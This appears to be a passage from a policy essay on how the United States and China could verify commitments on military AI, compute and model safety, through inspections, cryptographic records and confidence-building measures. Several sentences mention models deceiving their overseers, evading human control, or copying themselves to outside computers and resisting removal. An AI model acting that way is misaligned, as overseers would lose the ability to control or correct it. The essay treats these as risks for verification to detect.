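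The word "involved" is also unclear. A 2023 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each target. In 2018 China proposed a narrow definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons. One feature in that definition was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Each country could therefore let machines choose targets and still say it was keeping the promise.

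Suppose the United States and China agreed on a clearer rule requiring a person to approve every target before a weapon fires. A state watching from outside could study videos of attacks, intercept radio signals and examine wreckage. A drone that fires a tenth of a second after spotting a truck has not waited for anyone's approval. But a drone that waits ten seconds may be just as autonomous, because a programmer can add a delay. A drone that strikes after losing its radio link may have chosen the target itself, or an operator may have chosen it before the link failed.

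A record of human approval would not show how much thought went into it. If m people review r proposed targets an hour, the time they have for each target is

t = 3,600m / r seconds.

If ten people review 1,800 targets an hour, each person has 20 seconds per target. The log would contain 1,800 approvals whether they studied every image or pressed the button without looking. The parties could set a minimum review time, but reviewers could wait it out without studying the images.

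To check the rule properly, inspectors would need the weapon's software, evidence that every weapon of that type ran the same version, and records of real attacks. Armed forces would be very reluctant to share these, because anyone who knows how a weapon recognises a target can work out how to fool it.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces could reveal less by keeping a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator did, and depositing a cryptographic commitment to it with a treaty organisation. If another country challenged an attack, the armed forces could open that one record. This would show that nobody had altered the record since the deposit, but not that every attack had a record.

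These difficulties help explain why Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of work. Their most promising methods are for data centres, where thousands of chips stay at a known address and run large jobs for months. A drone may need only one small chip, and an army can keep moving many thousands of drones. A software update could remove the approval step the day after an inspection without changing the hardware. Inspections would also probably stop in a war, when the rule would matter most.

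A promise can hold without verification if neither side wants to break it. Lonergan recalls that in 2024 the United States and China agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither would let the other inspect its nuclear command system. But a leader has little to gain from handing that decision to a machine, so G is small in the condition p > G / (G + L), and even weak monitoring may be enough.

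The temptation to skip human approval is greater with conventional weapons. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so developers have built drones that can finish an attack on their own. An army that always required a person's approval might lose to one that did not.

CNAS (2026) calls military AI the most tractable subject for US-China talks because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. That is a good reason to start there, but commitments on military AI would be among the hardest to verify.

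### Turning goals into claims that someone can check

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve authors from China, the United States and other countries published a paper through the Safe AI Forum. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that another country can check.

Xi's statement that AI must always remain under human control is a goal of this kind. It might lead to a claim that a developer can shut down every running copy of a model within ten minutes, which inspectors could test in a drill. It might also lead to a claim that a named person approves every large training run before it starts, which inspectors could check against records. Both claims could be true even if the model was deceiving its overseers, so a country could pass every check and still fall short of the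 goal. But evidence can settle a dispute over whether the shutdown took ten minutes.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Each might, for example, help verify a different part of the claim about approving training runs.

With oversight, auditors would read the approvals and ask the signers what they had known about the model. Auditors are best placed to judge whether an approval was serious. With proof, the developer would use cryptography to show that each approval existed before the run began and had not been changed, without revealing the model's code. With infrastructure, monitoring equipment on the chips, network or power supply would check for large runs that had no approval, including runs that nobody had recorded.

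Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are more developed than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. The paper does not commit either government, but it shows that Chinese and American researchers can describe the problem in the same terms, which the leaders' statements did not do.

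Some Chinese experts have made their own case for technical evidence. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong adds that developers need not be the only ones who hold these records.

Shih and colleagues also consider how to conduct verification research that both countries can trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same people, weighed whether different kinds of joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concluded that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable subjects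 for cooperation.

The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear tests. They signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground explosions, but the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. In August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site with their own instruments. The two countries agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

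A comparable AI experiment could start with a model whose weights are already public, such as one of the many open Chinese models. Teams from both countries could build the test equipment together, ask the model the same questions and compare the results. Neither country would risk exposing a secret model, so a successful experiment would not show that either was willing to submit one for testing.

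### What to do next

Lonergan would treat the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She looks to the Cold War for evidence of what such measures can do.

One Cold War example supports starting small. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European states, the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union agreed to give 21 days' notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops. Each government had to take the others' word that their notices were accurate and complete. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and agreed to accept up to three inspections a year in each country, with no right to refuse. The Soviet Union had never before accepted such inspections on its own territory, and the INF Treaty followed a year later.

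Moving from the Helsinki notices to inspectors took eleven years and a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. There may be less time with AI. But early measures could be more useful than the Helsinki notices if they also produced testing methods. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes sharing ways to test models for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering novel pathogens or evading human control. Tsinghua CISS would also begin with confidence-building, and with misuse by criminals and terrorists, which the two governments could work on together without inspecting each other.

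Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact can work without trust if it sets shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. For example, the parties might agree to stop training any model that could copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. This rule is more specific than a promise to exchange views, and it lets development continue until the danger appears.

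However, the developer would usually see the warning sign first, in its own laboratory. If a Chinese company's model failed such a test, Washington would need to know that the test had taken place, what the result was and whether the company had stopped training. Wagman's plan can work without goodwill, but it still needs verification because each side has to be confident that the other is also holding back.

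A third approach is to bargain. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to restrict China's progress unless it agrees to a deal that binds both countries. Chip controls are an obvious source of leverage, since Washington could offer to relax them in exchange for a slowdown and access for inspectors.

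Salib's case is strongest while China needs American chips. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it tried to build its own supply, although he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right about both, the United States has leverage but is gradually losing it. Pressure might also make Beijing more suspicious of inspectors, especially if it believed Washington would use their findings to target the next round of controls.

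Neither government seems likely to let inspectors in. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules. Xi called for coordination but did not offer access to inspectors.

China and the United States already let foreign inspectors from the OPCW visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But when Congress put the convention into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and banned inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Both countries might accept inspections of commercial data centres on similar terms, but probably not of military ones. A neutral data centre would help only with models that their owners agreed to submit.

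Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Even without settling any of these disputes, they could make some progress there by agreeing on a single written version of the military promise and defining which incidents each country has to report.

### Whether two countries are enough

The United States and China can run an incident channel and make promises between their armed forces without involving other countries. A limit on compute would need more participants, because much of the equipment comes from TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands and the South Korean memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung.

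These companies' records would help inspectors estimate how many chips exist. They matter particularly to China, because most of the chips in American data centres come from Taiwan. To check an American declaration independently, China would want TSMC's production figures, and so would need help from Taiwan, whose government it does not recognise. The United States would need access to factories in China to count the chips made there. Neither country could learn the world total from the other's records alone.

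A wider coalition, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would also leave developers fewer countries in which to rent chips for a forbidden project. According to another Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis, the two countries need to lay the foundation for AI safety but cannot achieve it by themselves, since some protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be global.

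A larger group would need a shared inspectorate sooner than two countries would. If each of n countries inspected all the others separately, they would need n(n − 1) sets of inspections, which is two for two countries and 90 for ten. A joint body could inspect each of the ten once and report to all of them. It could also employ inspectors from countries that neither Washington nor Beijing regards as a rival. But more governments would see sensitive findings and would have to agree on what they meant.

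The United Nations offers a place to discuss such a body but has not created one. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others discuss policy. Neither can carry out inspections, and both deal only with non-military AI. The United States voted against the panel's proposed membership in February 2026.

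UN members have separately discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a treaty, and they had not agreed on one by the end of 2025. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has described methods that verification could use, including audit trails that are hard to falsify, evidence from hardware and protection for whistleblowers. The panel could independently assess those methods for countries outside the bilateral talks, but the United States and China would still have to decide whether to let anyone use them.
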